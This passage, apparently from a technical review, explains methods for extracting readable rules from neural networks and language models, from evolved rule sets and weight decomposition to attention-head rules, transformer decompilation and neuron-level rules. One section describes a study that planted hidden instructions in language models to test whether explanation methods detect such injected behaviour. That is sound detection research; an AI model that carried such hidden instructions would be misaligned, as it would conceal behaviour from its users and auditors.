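The first objective is the share of cases on which the rule set gives the same answer as the network, which the paper calls accuracy and this report calls fidelity. The second, conciseness, is the negative of the number of conditions, so rule sets with fewer conditions score higher. When both objectives apply, the search favours a rule set if every set that beats it on one objective is worse on the other.

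Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, using networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. They trained each network on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the distribution, and kept patients with extreme values for a separate test. They also evolved rules without the original records, using the network's outputs for random inputs within each measurement's original range. The table gives accuracy on the real diagnoses, averaged over ten runs with the first objective alone, and "no data" marks the rules evolved from random inputs.

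| Data, middle share | Network, inside | Rules, inside | No data, inside | Network, outside | Rules, outside | No data, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.759 | 0.909 | 0.867 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 0.979 | 0.938 | 0.883 | 0.887 | 0.938 | 0.908 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 0.925 | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.987 | 0.933 | 0.887 |
| Heart disease, 80% | 0.888 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.777 | 0.829 | 0.800 |
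| Heart disease, 90% | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.744 | 0.844 | 0.828 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 0.902 | 0.886 | 0.849 | 0.719 | 0.857 | 0.834 |
| Diabetes, 80% | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.691 | 0.692 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Diabetes, 90% | 0.726 | 0.712 | 0.705 | 0.697 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| Diabetes, 95% | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.711 | 0.717 | 0.708 | 0.701 |

The network was more accurate than the rules in eight of nine settings inside the familiar range, but the rules were more accurate in seven outside it. They were also usually more accurate than rules that the same kind of search evolved from the real diagnoses. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out noise in the diagnoses and that rules extrapolate better because they are simpler.

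The rules do worse as descriptions of the network. The rules and the network disagree whenever one is right about a patient and the other is wrong, so the share of patients they disagree on is at least the difference between their accuracies. For breast cancer with the middle 80%, that difference is 0.909 − 0.759 = 0.150 outside the range, so they disagree on at least 15% of those patients. Inside the range, the network made no mistakes, so they disagree only where the rules are wrong, which is on 5.3% of patients. The rules therefore describe the network less well outside the range, even though they diagnose those patients more accurately than it does. An auditor who read only the rules would miss the network's errors on at least 15% of the patients outside the range.

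The published accuracies do not determine the exact disagreement, which could be larger. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026, *Symbols and Neurons*) reviewed 273 studies and found that evaluation practices vary widely. They recommend reporting measures of faithfulness alongside accuracy. The perfect score inside the range also needs caution, because Kodavanti and colleagues mention that the data there were limited.

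Without the original records, accuracy inside the range fell in all nine settings, by between 0.7 and 7.5 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that random inputs often land where the network had little training data, so the rules copy its unreliable answers. If so, these rules may describe the network better over the full range of inputs even though they diagnose real patients worse, but accuracy alone cannot show whether they do either.

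### How long a rule may be

Limiting a rule's length makes it readable, but can also leave out most of what the network does. When Kodavanti and colleagues added the conciseness objective, the average number of conditions for breast cancer with the middle 80% fell from about 39 to 1.5, so in some runs at most one condition must have separated the two diagnoses. Accuracy stayed at 0.947 inside the range and rose to 0.925 outside it, which raises the minimum disagreement with the network there to 16.6%. A rule that short can be a good diagnostic test, but an auditor can't learn from it how the network uses the other measurements.

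Longer descriptions can follow a model much more closely. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave the language model GPT-6 Astra a tool that returned only a clinical model's predictions. GPT-6 Astra audited 32 models that predict how stroke patients fare, including eight neural networks, and wrote a formula to imitate each one. The formulas matched the models' scores with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler formula that the researchers fitted. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the simpler formula. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with an average R² of 0.941.

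Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs. A script written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failures described real but small steps in a model's output, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that the checks did not find in the model. Further queries can test all such reports, because they concern only the model's outputs.

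M-of-N tests can help a tree match the network more closely without adding questions. In one of Craven's DNA tasks, a tree with a single M-of-N question matched the network better than much larger trees with one condition per question. On another task, fidelity kept rising as the tree grew, so the user had to decide how much fidelity to give up for a tree that people could read.

### From tables to text

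A prompt to a language model has no columns for a rule to test, so Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, converts text into scores. The language model rates each topic from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, such as how common or how positive it is, and then writes an explanation of the topic. Further scores measure features of the explanation, such as length and reading difficulty.

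Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, grows many small decision trees on these scores, treats each path through a tree as a candidate rule, and uses a penalised linear model to select the rules that best predict the output. At both stages it favours properties with high SHAP values, which estimate how much each property contributes to the output. Sovrano gave five language models hidden instructions, such as to write at length about uncommon, positive topics, so that there would be known rules to look for.

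RuleSHAP ranked the exact rule first for 57% of the planted effects on average, compared with 31% for RuleFit, the method it builds on. Single decision trees never recovered an exact rule. Part of RuleSHAP's improvement is in stating the rule exactly, since its top-ranked rules were almost no better than RuleFit's at picking out the affected topics. RuleSHAP also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per language model, far too many to read in full. Its rules can use only the chosen scores, so it cannot identify a property that those scores don't measure.

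## Extracting rules from weights and hidden units

Anyone who has a network's weights can derive its rule without running the network on any applicants. In this approach, called decompositional, the analyst works out when each hidden unit switches on, writes this as a condition, and combines the conditions layer by layer until they depend only on the inputs.

### Deriving the two-of-three rule

The lending network's score is 2·h1 − 2·h2 + 0.5, where h1 = max(0, I − D) and h2 = max(0, P + D − I). The unit h1 is above 0 only for applicants with a steady income and no default. For them P + D − I is at most 0, so h2 is 0, and the two units are never on together. If h2 is 0, the score is at least 0.5 and the lender approves. If h2 is 1 or more, h1 is 0, the score is at most −1.5 and the lender refuses. With yes-or-no inputs h2 cannot fall between 0 and 1, so the lender refuses exactly when

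P + D − I ≥ 1

Now let N = 1 − I, so that N is 1 for an applicant without a steady income. Replacing I with 1 − N gives

P + D + N ≥ 2

The lender refuses anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a flagged postcode, a past default and no steady income. This is the two-of-three rule again, but the weights also show that unit h2 determines the decision, while h1 only raises the scores of people who would get the loan anyway.

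### Searching for subsets of weights

For a unit with many unequal weights, the classical method is to search for sets of weights large enough to activate it. The analyst first replaces each input that has a negative weight with its negation, as N replaced I above, so that all weights are positive and the unit has a threshold to reach. The program then tests each weight alone, then each pair, each triple and so on. Every set whose sum reaches the threshold becomes a rule, unless it only adds conditions to a shorter rule. In h2, the three weights are each 1 and the threshold is 2, so no single weight is enough, each pair becomes a rule, and the triple is redundant.

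A unit with n yes-or-no inputs has 2^n subsets of inputs, the same as the number of rows in the full table, so with dozens of inputs, searching the subsets is as impractical as writing out the table. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* lists common shortcuts, such as capping the number of conditions or testing only combinations that occur in the data, but both can miss rules.

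The classical methods also treat a hidden unit as either on or off, which does not suit ReLU units. For applicant 011, h2 is 2 rather than 1. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) uses the units' actual values instead. The program divides the possible inputs into regions in which each unit is either 0 or a weighted sum. It adds up these sums for the next layer, checks where the total is above 0, and divides the regions further where necessary. The final rules agree with the network on every input, provided that all inputs are categories, so a lender would first have to sort ages or incomes into bands.

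Extracting exact rules produced very long lists, even for networks with only nine hidden units. A task on rating cars, with 1,728 possible inputs, needed 182 rules for one of the two answers, and a task on predicting income needed 12,802. Part of this length is artificial, because the program considers inputs in a fixed order, which splits some rules into several. Keeping only the rules that matched at least one training case left 134 to 553 rules per task, with a fidelity of 94.5% to 99.2%.

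The full list has a particular advantage on cases that the network gets wrong, such as a refused applicant who would have repaid. Lal and Mithal compared it with a simple version of TREPAN, which fitted a tree to the network's outputs on the training data. Across four tasks, the tree agreed with the network on 93.6% to 98.4% of all test cases, but on only 38.5% to 90.4% of the cases the network got wrong. The 38.5% probably represents 5 of 13 misclassified cars, and the full TREPAN, which generates extra cases, might have done better. Shortening the exact list can remove its advantage. On nursery admissions, the shortened list matched 53.1% of the network's errors, while the tree matched 87.5%.

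### DeepRED and ECLAIRE

Later methods replaced the search through weights with decision trees. DeepRED, an early method of this kind for networks with several hidden layers, describes each layer in terms of the one before. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) outlines the approach. DeepRED first fits a tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer, which gives rules with conditions such as "h2 is above 0.5". For each condition, it fits another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds, and it repeats this until it reaches the inputs. DeepRED also prunes unneeded inputs to limit the work, as *Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes.

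Merging these trees is expensive. If a rule has three conditions and each has four alternative replacements, the program must write out 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the next layer multiplies them again. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with a method called ECLAIRE, which replaces a rule's whole set of conditions at once:

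1. Run the training cases through the network and record every hidden layer's values and the final answer.
2. For each hidden layer separately, learn rules that predict the answer from that layer's values.
3. For each of these rules, mark every case by whether all the rule's conditions hold, and learn rules that predict the mark from the inputs.
4. Pool the resulting rules from all layers and let them vote.

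In the lending network, step 2 could produce the rule "refuse if h2 is above 0.5". Step 3 would then mark applicants 001, 010, 011 and 111 and look for conditions on I, D and P that identify them. A three-condition rule with four replacements now becomes four rules instead of 64.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a slightly improved version of DeepRED and with a tree learner that was trained only on the network's answers for the training cases. Each table cell gives fidelity, number of rules and running time in seconds.

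| Task | Network's answers only | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 53.0% / 1 / 0.2 | 88.1% / 9,150 / 391 | 91.4% / 87 / 4 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 93.0% / 22 / 21 | 92.3% / 4,141 / 329 | 94.7% / 48 / 61 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% / 13 / 17 | 89.3% / 599 / 523 | 89.4% / 30 / 54 |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 85.4% / 58 / 3 | 81.0% / 5,143 / 708 | 87.4% / 396 / 58 |
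| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 94.1% / 151 / 87 | 86.4% / 263 / 3,983 | 94.6% / 1,485 / 2,931 |
| Letter recognition | 60.3% / 468 / 5 | 4.1% / 16,203 / 2,849 | 55.7% / 1,219 / 473 |

ECLAIRE was clearly better than DeepRED, but its advantage over rules learned from the network's answers alone was large only on XOR. In that task, the right answer depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is above one half, and eight other inputs are irrelevant. Neither relevant input is informative by itself, so a decision tree that splits on one input at a time has no good first split. The hidden units have already combined the two inputs, and ECLAIRE can use that combination. On the next four tasks, its lead was at most two percentage points, and it needed more rules and more time.

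Letter recognition has 26 possible answers, so few cases satisfy any one hidden-layer rule, and trees perform poorly on such rare events. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues raised ECLAIRE's fidelity to 64.7% by also extracting rules directly from the inputs, which combines decomposition with querying.

Both methods use the network's hidden values, but they fit trees to those values on only a sample of cases. Their rules can therefore fail to match the network on other inputs, just as a surrogate's can.

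### Networks built to be read

A designer can instead restrict the network so that each unit is a logical formula. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic in which statements can be partly true, with values from 0 to 1:

NOT x = 1 − x

x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x OR y = min(1, x + y)

With values of 0 and 1, this is ordinary logic. Values in between can give surprising results. For example, joining two half-true statements with AND gives 0.

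Each unit in such a network multiplies its inputs by weights of 1 or −1, sums them, adds a bias, and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. If p of the weights are 1 and n are −1, the unit computes the AND of its inputs when the bias is 1 − p, and the OR when the bias is n. In both cases, the inputs with weight −1 are negated.

Unit h1 passes this test. It has one positive and one negative weight, and its bias of 0 equals 1 − p, so it computes "steady income AND NOT past default". Unit h2 fails even if its output is cut off at 1, because with two positive weights and one negative, it would need a bias of −1 to be an AND or 1 to be an OR, and its bias is 0.

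For such units, Leandro splits the sum into smaller steps and keeps the closest formula. One split of h2 gives "(flagged postcode OR past default) AND NOT steady income". This is right for seven of the eight applicants but would approve 111, whom the network refuses. Leandro measures closeness as

λ = e^(−mean absolute error)

The mean error here is 1/8, so λ is about 0.88. λ measures how accurate the approximation is overall, but doesn't show which applicant it gets wrong.

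Training must therefore push every weight to −1, 0 or 1 and every bias to a whole number. Leandro tried three methods. The first uses a faster method related to gradient descent, adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and gradually rounds the weights at the end. The second computes with rounded weights but applies each correction to unrounded copies. The third adds a penalty w²(1 − w²), which is 0 only at the three permitted values, and another that pulls weights towards 0. The first method produced whole-number weights in all ten runs on one task and in none on another. The other two always produced whole-number weights, but often gave units that needed splitting.

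Much accuracy appears to be lost, although Leandro trained no ordinary networks for comparison. On heart disease, the three methods averaged 57.0%, 60.7% and 60.0%. Predicting that every patient was healthy would also have scored 60.7% (37 of the 61 test patients). The best result came from an artificial task, MONK-3, where one run gave a formula that needed no approximation and was right on 97.2% of test cases, though the ten runs averaged 71.4%. Leandro also presents a heart-disease formula with 85% accuracy, but this figure needs checking because the formula comes from the penalty method, which scored 60.0% in each of its ten runs in the main results.

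Rounding a network's weights can also make it fail. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) compared several networks that learn logical formulas, and one rival design failed once its weights were made discrete. Accuracy should therefore be measured on the formula itself rather than on the network before rounding.

A less strict design loses less accuracy. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to imitate a larger one and lets each unit learn its own curve in place of the ReLU. The points where a curve turns from rising to falling divide the unit's range into conditions, which a program assembles into rules. The rules lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. They come from the small network, so they describe the larger one only as far as the imitation succeeded.

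### Rules over image filters

Images have no columns such as income or postcode to build rules from, and a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Convolutional networks, a common type for images, slide small pattern detectors called filters across the picture. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) builds rules from the filters in the last convolutional layer. It compares each filter's output with a threshold, which turns every image into a row of yes-or-no values. A rule learner then finds rules that predict the class from these rows.

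The learner produces default rules with exceptions. *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (2018) describes an early version, which starts with a rule that covers everything and adds conditions to narrow it. For the cases it still covers wrongly, the program calls itself to learn an exception, which may have its own exceptions. In this form, the lending rule would become two rules, "refuse applicants who have defaulted before, unless they have a steady income and an unflagged postcode" and "refuse applicants who have a flagged postcode and no steady income".

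The rules replace the network's remaining layers and make the final classification, as *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025) explains. Using a single layer also avoids the loss of information that Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) met in *ERIC* when they chained approximations of several layers. If the approximations of three layers were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 86% of the time.

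NeSyFOLD matched its networks more closely than ERIC did, with far fewer rules. Padalkar and colleagues shortened the rules considerably further by training the filters to respond more sparsely, without losing accuracy or fidelity.

At first the rules refer to filters only by number, as Padalkar and colleagues note. Their program names each filter after the objects that overlap most with the areas where it responds, using images in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. A rule about filter 12 might then become a rule about beds.

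Naming a filter can fail even when the rule is accurate. An article by Research Outreach on ERIC reports that it was not always clear what the images that activate a filter had in common, and that two filters could respond to concepts the human eye cannot tell apart. Choosing a name by overlap can also mislead, since a filter that responds to pillows would also overlap with beds. No filter can get a name that is missing from the labels. Fidelity does not detect these errors, because renaming a filter changes none of the rule's outputs.

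### Querying and decomposition compared

| | Querying | Rules fitted to hidden values | Exact reading of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Outputs | Outputs and hidden values | All weights |
| Cost | Under 90 seconds in the tests of ECLAIRE | About 3 to 100 times as long in the same tests | Exponential in the worst case |
| Size of network | Any that the analyst can run | 248 hidden units in the largest test of ECLAIRE | 9 hidden units in the tests of NN2Rules |
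| What it can prove | That a rule is wrong, or right on the inputs tested | The same as querying | That a rule holds for every input |

An outside auditor who may test a lender's system but not inspect its internals has to work from its answers to queries. Even with full access, an auditor may find it too demanding to extract rules from the weights and hidden units. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, describe such decompositional methods as highly faithful but demanding, and fit a tree to the network's answers instead. They convert the tree into logical rules exactly, but the tree only approximates the network, so the rules also only approximate the network's decisions.

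An analyst who has the weights can sometimes prove one rule without extracting all of them. Thrun's validity interval analysis takes the range of inputs that a rule allows and calculates which values each unit could have. To check "approve anyone with a steady income and no default", the analyst sets I = 1 and D = 0 and lets P be anything from 0 to 1. Then h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the score is 2.5, whatever the postcode. An analyst who could only query the network would have to try each postcode value separately.

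Decomposition also assumes that single units are the right pieces to describe. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* warns that networks often spread one concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. A list of conditions on single units could then be accurate but make no sense to a reader, because the meaningful condition is a pattern across several units.

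## Finding rules inside language models

A language model that screens loan applications turns the text of each one into long lists of unlabelled numbers, with no separate inputs for income, defaults and postcodes. Anyone who wants to write down its rules must first choose a vocabulary, meaning the internal parts that the rules will refer to.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, each vector has 768 numbers. The transformer then updates these vectors layer by layer, and each layer has two parts.

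Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes a weighted average over that token and the ones before it, and adds the result to the token's vector. If an application mentions a past default and ends with "Decision:", a head can carry information about the default to the last token, where the model produces "approve" or "refuse".

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. Like the lending network, they have hidden units, which language model researchers usually call neurons. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by the neuron's current value and adds the result to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

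A rule could refer to these numbers directly, as in "refuse if number 412 is above 0.3", but a reader would learn nothing from it. The conditions have to refer to parts of the model that mean something, and researchers disagree about whether neurons do.

### Features or neurons

For several years, most researchers thought individual neurons were not a natural unit for understanding a network. Anthropic (2023) wrote that this was because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image network, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions.

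Two neurons are enough to store three concepts in this way:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can check for B by multiplying each neuron's value by B's number for that neuron, adding the two products, and replacing a negative total with 0. The result is about 1 if only B is present, and 0 if only A or only C is. All three concepts can therefore be read from the two neurons, although neither neuron stands for any one of them. This depends on the concepts rarely occurring together, because if A and B are both present, the result for each is only 0.5.

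A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for such directions. It rewrites a vector x as a sum of features:

x ≈ f1(x)·d1 + f2(x)·d2 + …

Here dj is the direction of feature j, and fj(x), which is never negative, measures how strongly the feature is present. Training favours sums close to x and penalises having many features active at once. One autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. But the features depend on the autoencoder's training as well as on the language model, and the usual summary measures often cannot distinguish features the model has learned from artefacts.

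In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Three years earlier, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and modern models.

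On this account, much of the apparent mixing comes from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". The first and last look unrelated unless you have seen the step between them. Cammarata also withdraws evidence for superposition that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to recover, but no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how an auditor treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

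Work from Anthropic's fellows programme supports part of this case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

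One of their examples shows how both views can be partly right. A neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to a mixture of topics, but its effect on the output has one meaning, which an automated description of when the neuron activates had missed.

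To interpret a neuron's contribution, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which estimates how changes to a vector in a middle layer affect the model's output, averaged over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens add very noisy values to this average, and offer a version that filters out much of the noise.

Even if every neuron were clear, a rule might have to mention many of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter for any one token. Their test model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*,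 measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same level. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons per token, so a full account of a single decision gets longer as models grow.

Neurons are parts of the model itself, so an analyst can switch one off without first training an autoencoder. But they exist only in the MLP layers. An attention head's output has no hidden units of its own, so rules for heads still need features.

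### Rules for attention heads

Naming a feature does not explain what makes it active. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive the conditions from a head's weights. The head scores how relevant an earlier token i is to the current token t:

score(t, i) = xtᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xi

W_Q and W_K are two of the head's weight matrices. Replacing both vectors with their sums of features, and leaving out the autoencoder's error, turns the score into a sum over pairs of features:

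score(t, i) = Σ fj(xt) · fk(xi) · A(j, k), where A(j, k) = djᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dk

The number A(j, k) depends only on the weights and the two directions. It is the attention score that a token with feature j gives to an earlier token with feature k. The head converts these scores into shares that add up to 1 by taking e^score for each token and dividing by the total. A second number, V(k), is the amount by which feature k raises or lowers a given output feature once it receives attention.

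If A and V are both high, they produce a skip-gram rule of the form "this earlier word, then that word, promotes this output", such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". In GPT-2 small, one feature in the first layer activates when "then" follows an earlier "If", and this pair of words explains most of the feature's behaviour.

If A is high but V is low or negative, the result is an absence rule, under which an earlier word suppresses the output. "Montreal … speaks" would suppress "English", for example, although Montreal is a Canadian city. Suppression works because attention shares add up to 1, so a word that attracts attention takes it away from others. Friedman and colleagues found a feature that responds to "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless the address contains "twitter". The weights give these values:

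| Earlier token | A, from "com" | V |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| twitter | 0.097 | −0.007 |

Suppose that each of these features has a strength of 10 and that other tokens receive no attention. Without "twitter", the token "://" gets all the attention and contributes 10 × 0.119 = 1.19 to the output feature. With "twitter", the scores are 100 × 0.079 = 7.9 for "://" and 100 × 0.097 = 9.7 for "twitter", which become attention shares of 14% and 86%. The output feature then receives 0.14 × 1.19 − 0.86 × 0.07, or about 0.11. The small difference in A removes most of the signal, even though "twitter" contributes almost nothing to the output directly.

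A counting rule depends on how often a word occurs. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. An attention head can count if a marker at the start of the text absorbs the attention that no other token attracts. If the marker has four times the weight of one "games", n occurrences get a share of n/(n + 4) of the attention. This share is 0.33 for two occurrences and 0.43 for three, so a threshold of 0.4 would mean "at least three". A counting rule can also compare how often two words occur, if one promotes the output and the other suppresses it.

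GPT-2 small has about 604 million pairs of input features, too many to list for every output feature. Friedman and colleagues therefore took the 100 features with the highest V and, for each, the 100 features with the highest A. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs and tested whether the top-ranked pairs predicted when the output feature was active. About 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of features well, although the descriptions were worse in later layers.

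The test was fairly easy. It used the texts on which a feature was most active and random texts on which it was inactive. Random texts seldom resemble those that activate a feature strongly, so the test would rarely expose a rule that was too broad.

Absence rules were common. According to the abstract, over a quarter of features have them even in the first layer, and according to the results section, a majority of features with skip-gram rules do. These counts are rough estimates because they come only from the weights of each feature's strongest pair. To confirm the effect in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues added the suppressing word to texts that activated a feature. The feature's activity fell, and fell further with each extra copy of the word.

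Someone who names features from their most active examples will usually miss these rules, because the suppressing word appears in texts where the feature is weak or inactive. They would probably name the web-address feature "end of a web address", since its most active examples contain no sign of the exception. A reader could make the same mistake with the lending network, whose two highest scores, both 2.5, go to applicants 100 and 101. If they saw only these two, they would conclude that postcodes make no difference.

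### Decompiling a transformer into a program

An attention rule covers one head, whereas a decision usually depends on many heads and MLP layers together. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recover a program for an entire transformer, provided that it is small. They write the program in D-RASP, a variant of a language designed to mirror what transformers compute. A D-RASP program starts with the tokens and their positions and has four main operations:

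- Select scores how much attention each position gives to each earlier one.
- Aggregate averages values over positions, weighted by those scores.
- An element-wise operation transforms the values at one position, as an MLP layer does.
- Project turns values into scores for the next token.

The main obstacle to an exact translation is layer normalisation, a step that divides each vector by its own standard deviation. The divisor changes with every input, so the contributions to a vector do not simply add up. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace it:

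γ·(x − mean)/(standard deviation) + β becomes γ′·(x − mean) + β

If this replacement is exact, the transformer provably has a D-RASP program with identical outputs. The program treats every path through the layers separately, so its length grows exponentially with depth. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a transformer with one layer of four heads became a program of 56 lines, and one with four such layers became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

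The next step, causal pruning, shortens the program. It replaces parts with constants wherever this barely changes the output, then swaps the remaining matrices for simple operations, such as "same token" or "previous position", where possible. Huang and colleagues count the program as a success if it matches the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. This test of fidelity is strict, because one different prediction anywhere in the answer makes the whole input a mismatch. Pruning reduced both programs for finding the most frequent symbol to the same three steps: count the symbols, use the counts as scores, and output the highest-scoring symbol.

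Another recovered program reads a string of brackets and determines which symbols may come next. The brackets must balance and may nest at most four deep. The program averages over everything it has read so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start of the string. An element-wise operation then applies three conditions:

- An opening bracket may follow if (opening − closing) < 4 × (start marker).
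- A closing bracket may follow if opening > closing.
- The string may end if opening = closing.

The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is 1 divided by the length, and the program can use it to turn shares back into counts. After "(()", the shares are 2/4 for opening brackets, 1/4 for closing brackets and 1/4 for the start marker. The difference between opening and closing is 1/4, which is less than 4 × 1/4, so another opening bracket can follow. After "((((", the difference is 4/5, which equals 4 × 1/5, so another opening bracket can't follow. The same comparison works for a string of any length. Huang and colleagues inferred the three conditions from the operation's outputs on sample inputs, since no ready-made operation matched it.

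The researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The table shows how often decompilation succeeded. A formal language here is a set of strings that follow a pattern, such as balanced brackets.

| Type of task | Best transformer worked on longer inputs | Tasks | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
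| Formal language | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | no | 3 | 0 |

Transformers that had learned a general solution thus usually contained a short program, while decompilation found none in the others. It may have failed on those because they behave erratically on long inputs, which no short program could match. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six transformers that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on the longest ones. When they required the program to match the transformer only on short inputs, decompilation worked for three of the six.

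A failed decompilation also does not prove that a transformer has no simple rule. In five formal languages, the method failed even though the transformer performed well on long inputs, because the constant could not replace layer normalisation. One of these was the bracket task with a maximum depth of three, although the method succeeded at depths of two, four and twelve.

Ten transformers were trained to find the most frequent symbol, each from different random starting weights. Pruning left seven different sets of connections across the ten, but all ten reduced to the same program. Different weights can therefore implement the same rule, as with the two versions of the lending network's score.

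Each of these transformers learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because its training text is so varied, but they suggest that language models may contain short programs for particular tasks. One piece of evidence is that one of the recovered programs matches the induction head, a mechanism for copying text that other researchers have found in real language models.

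### Attaching rules to neurons

Another way to deal with a large model is to explain only one kind of behaviour. Sovrano and colleagues do this with a method called MechaRule, which finds neurons that a task depends on and attaches a readable rule to each. Their arithmetic test used the four basic operations on whole numbers from 0 to 299. The method has four steps:

1. Learn rules that predict which problems the model gets right. Another language model compares right and wrong answers and proposes properties for these rules, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". RuleSHAP then combines the properties into rules.
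2. Use these rules to divide the problems into two groups, and estimate from the model's gradients which neurons might matter for the difference.
3. Ablate the candidate neurons in groups, replacing their values with averages. If the ablation clearly changes fewer than 20% of answers in both sets of problems, discard the whole group of neurons. Otherwise, split it in half and repeat.
4. For each neuron that remains, record which answers change when it alone is ablated, and learn a rule that predicts these changes.

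Step 3 avoids most of the tests. If one neuron among 1,024 is influential, repeated halving finds it in about 20 tests instead of 1,024. Where it was feasible to test every neuron separately, Sovrano and colleagues' search found 97.0% of the neurons with the largest effects, using about 2% of the computation. The search can miss a neuron whose effect disappears when others in its group are ablated as well.

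The last column of the table shows how many neurons had a rule that also predicted well on new problems. The cut-off was a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.70, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance.

| Model | Correct answers before ablation | Influential neurons | Neurons with a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

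The result for Qwen2-7B is good, with rules for 84% of its influential neurons. The result for GPT-J-6B is weak evidence about arithmetic, because the model hardly ever gets an answer right. Across all the settings, which include a second task, only 399 of the 1,749 influential neurons got a rule that predicted well. An analyst would know that the other neurons matter, but not when.

The rules learned in step 1 helped less than the method's design might suggest. Sovrano and colleagues still obtained 342 good rules when they divided the examples by the model's internal state instead of by those rules. They obtained 124 good rules when they used deliberately wrong rules, learned from shuffled labels.

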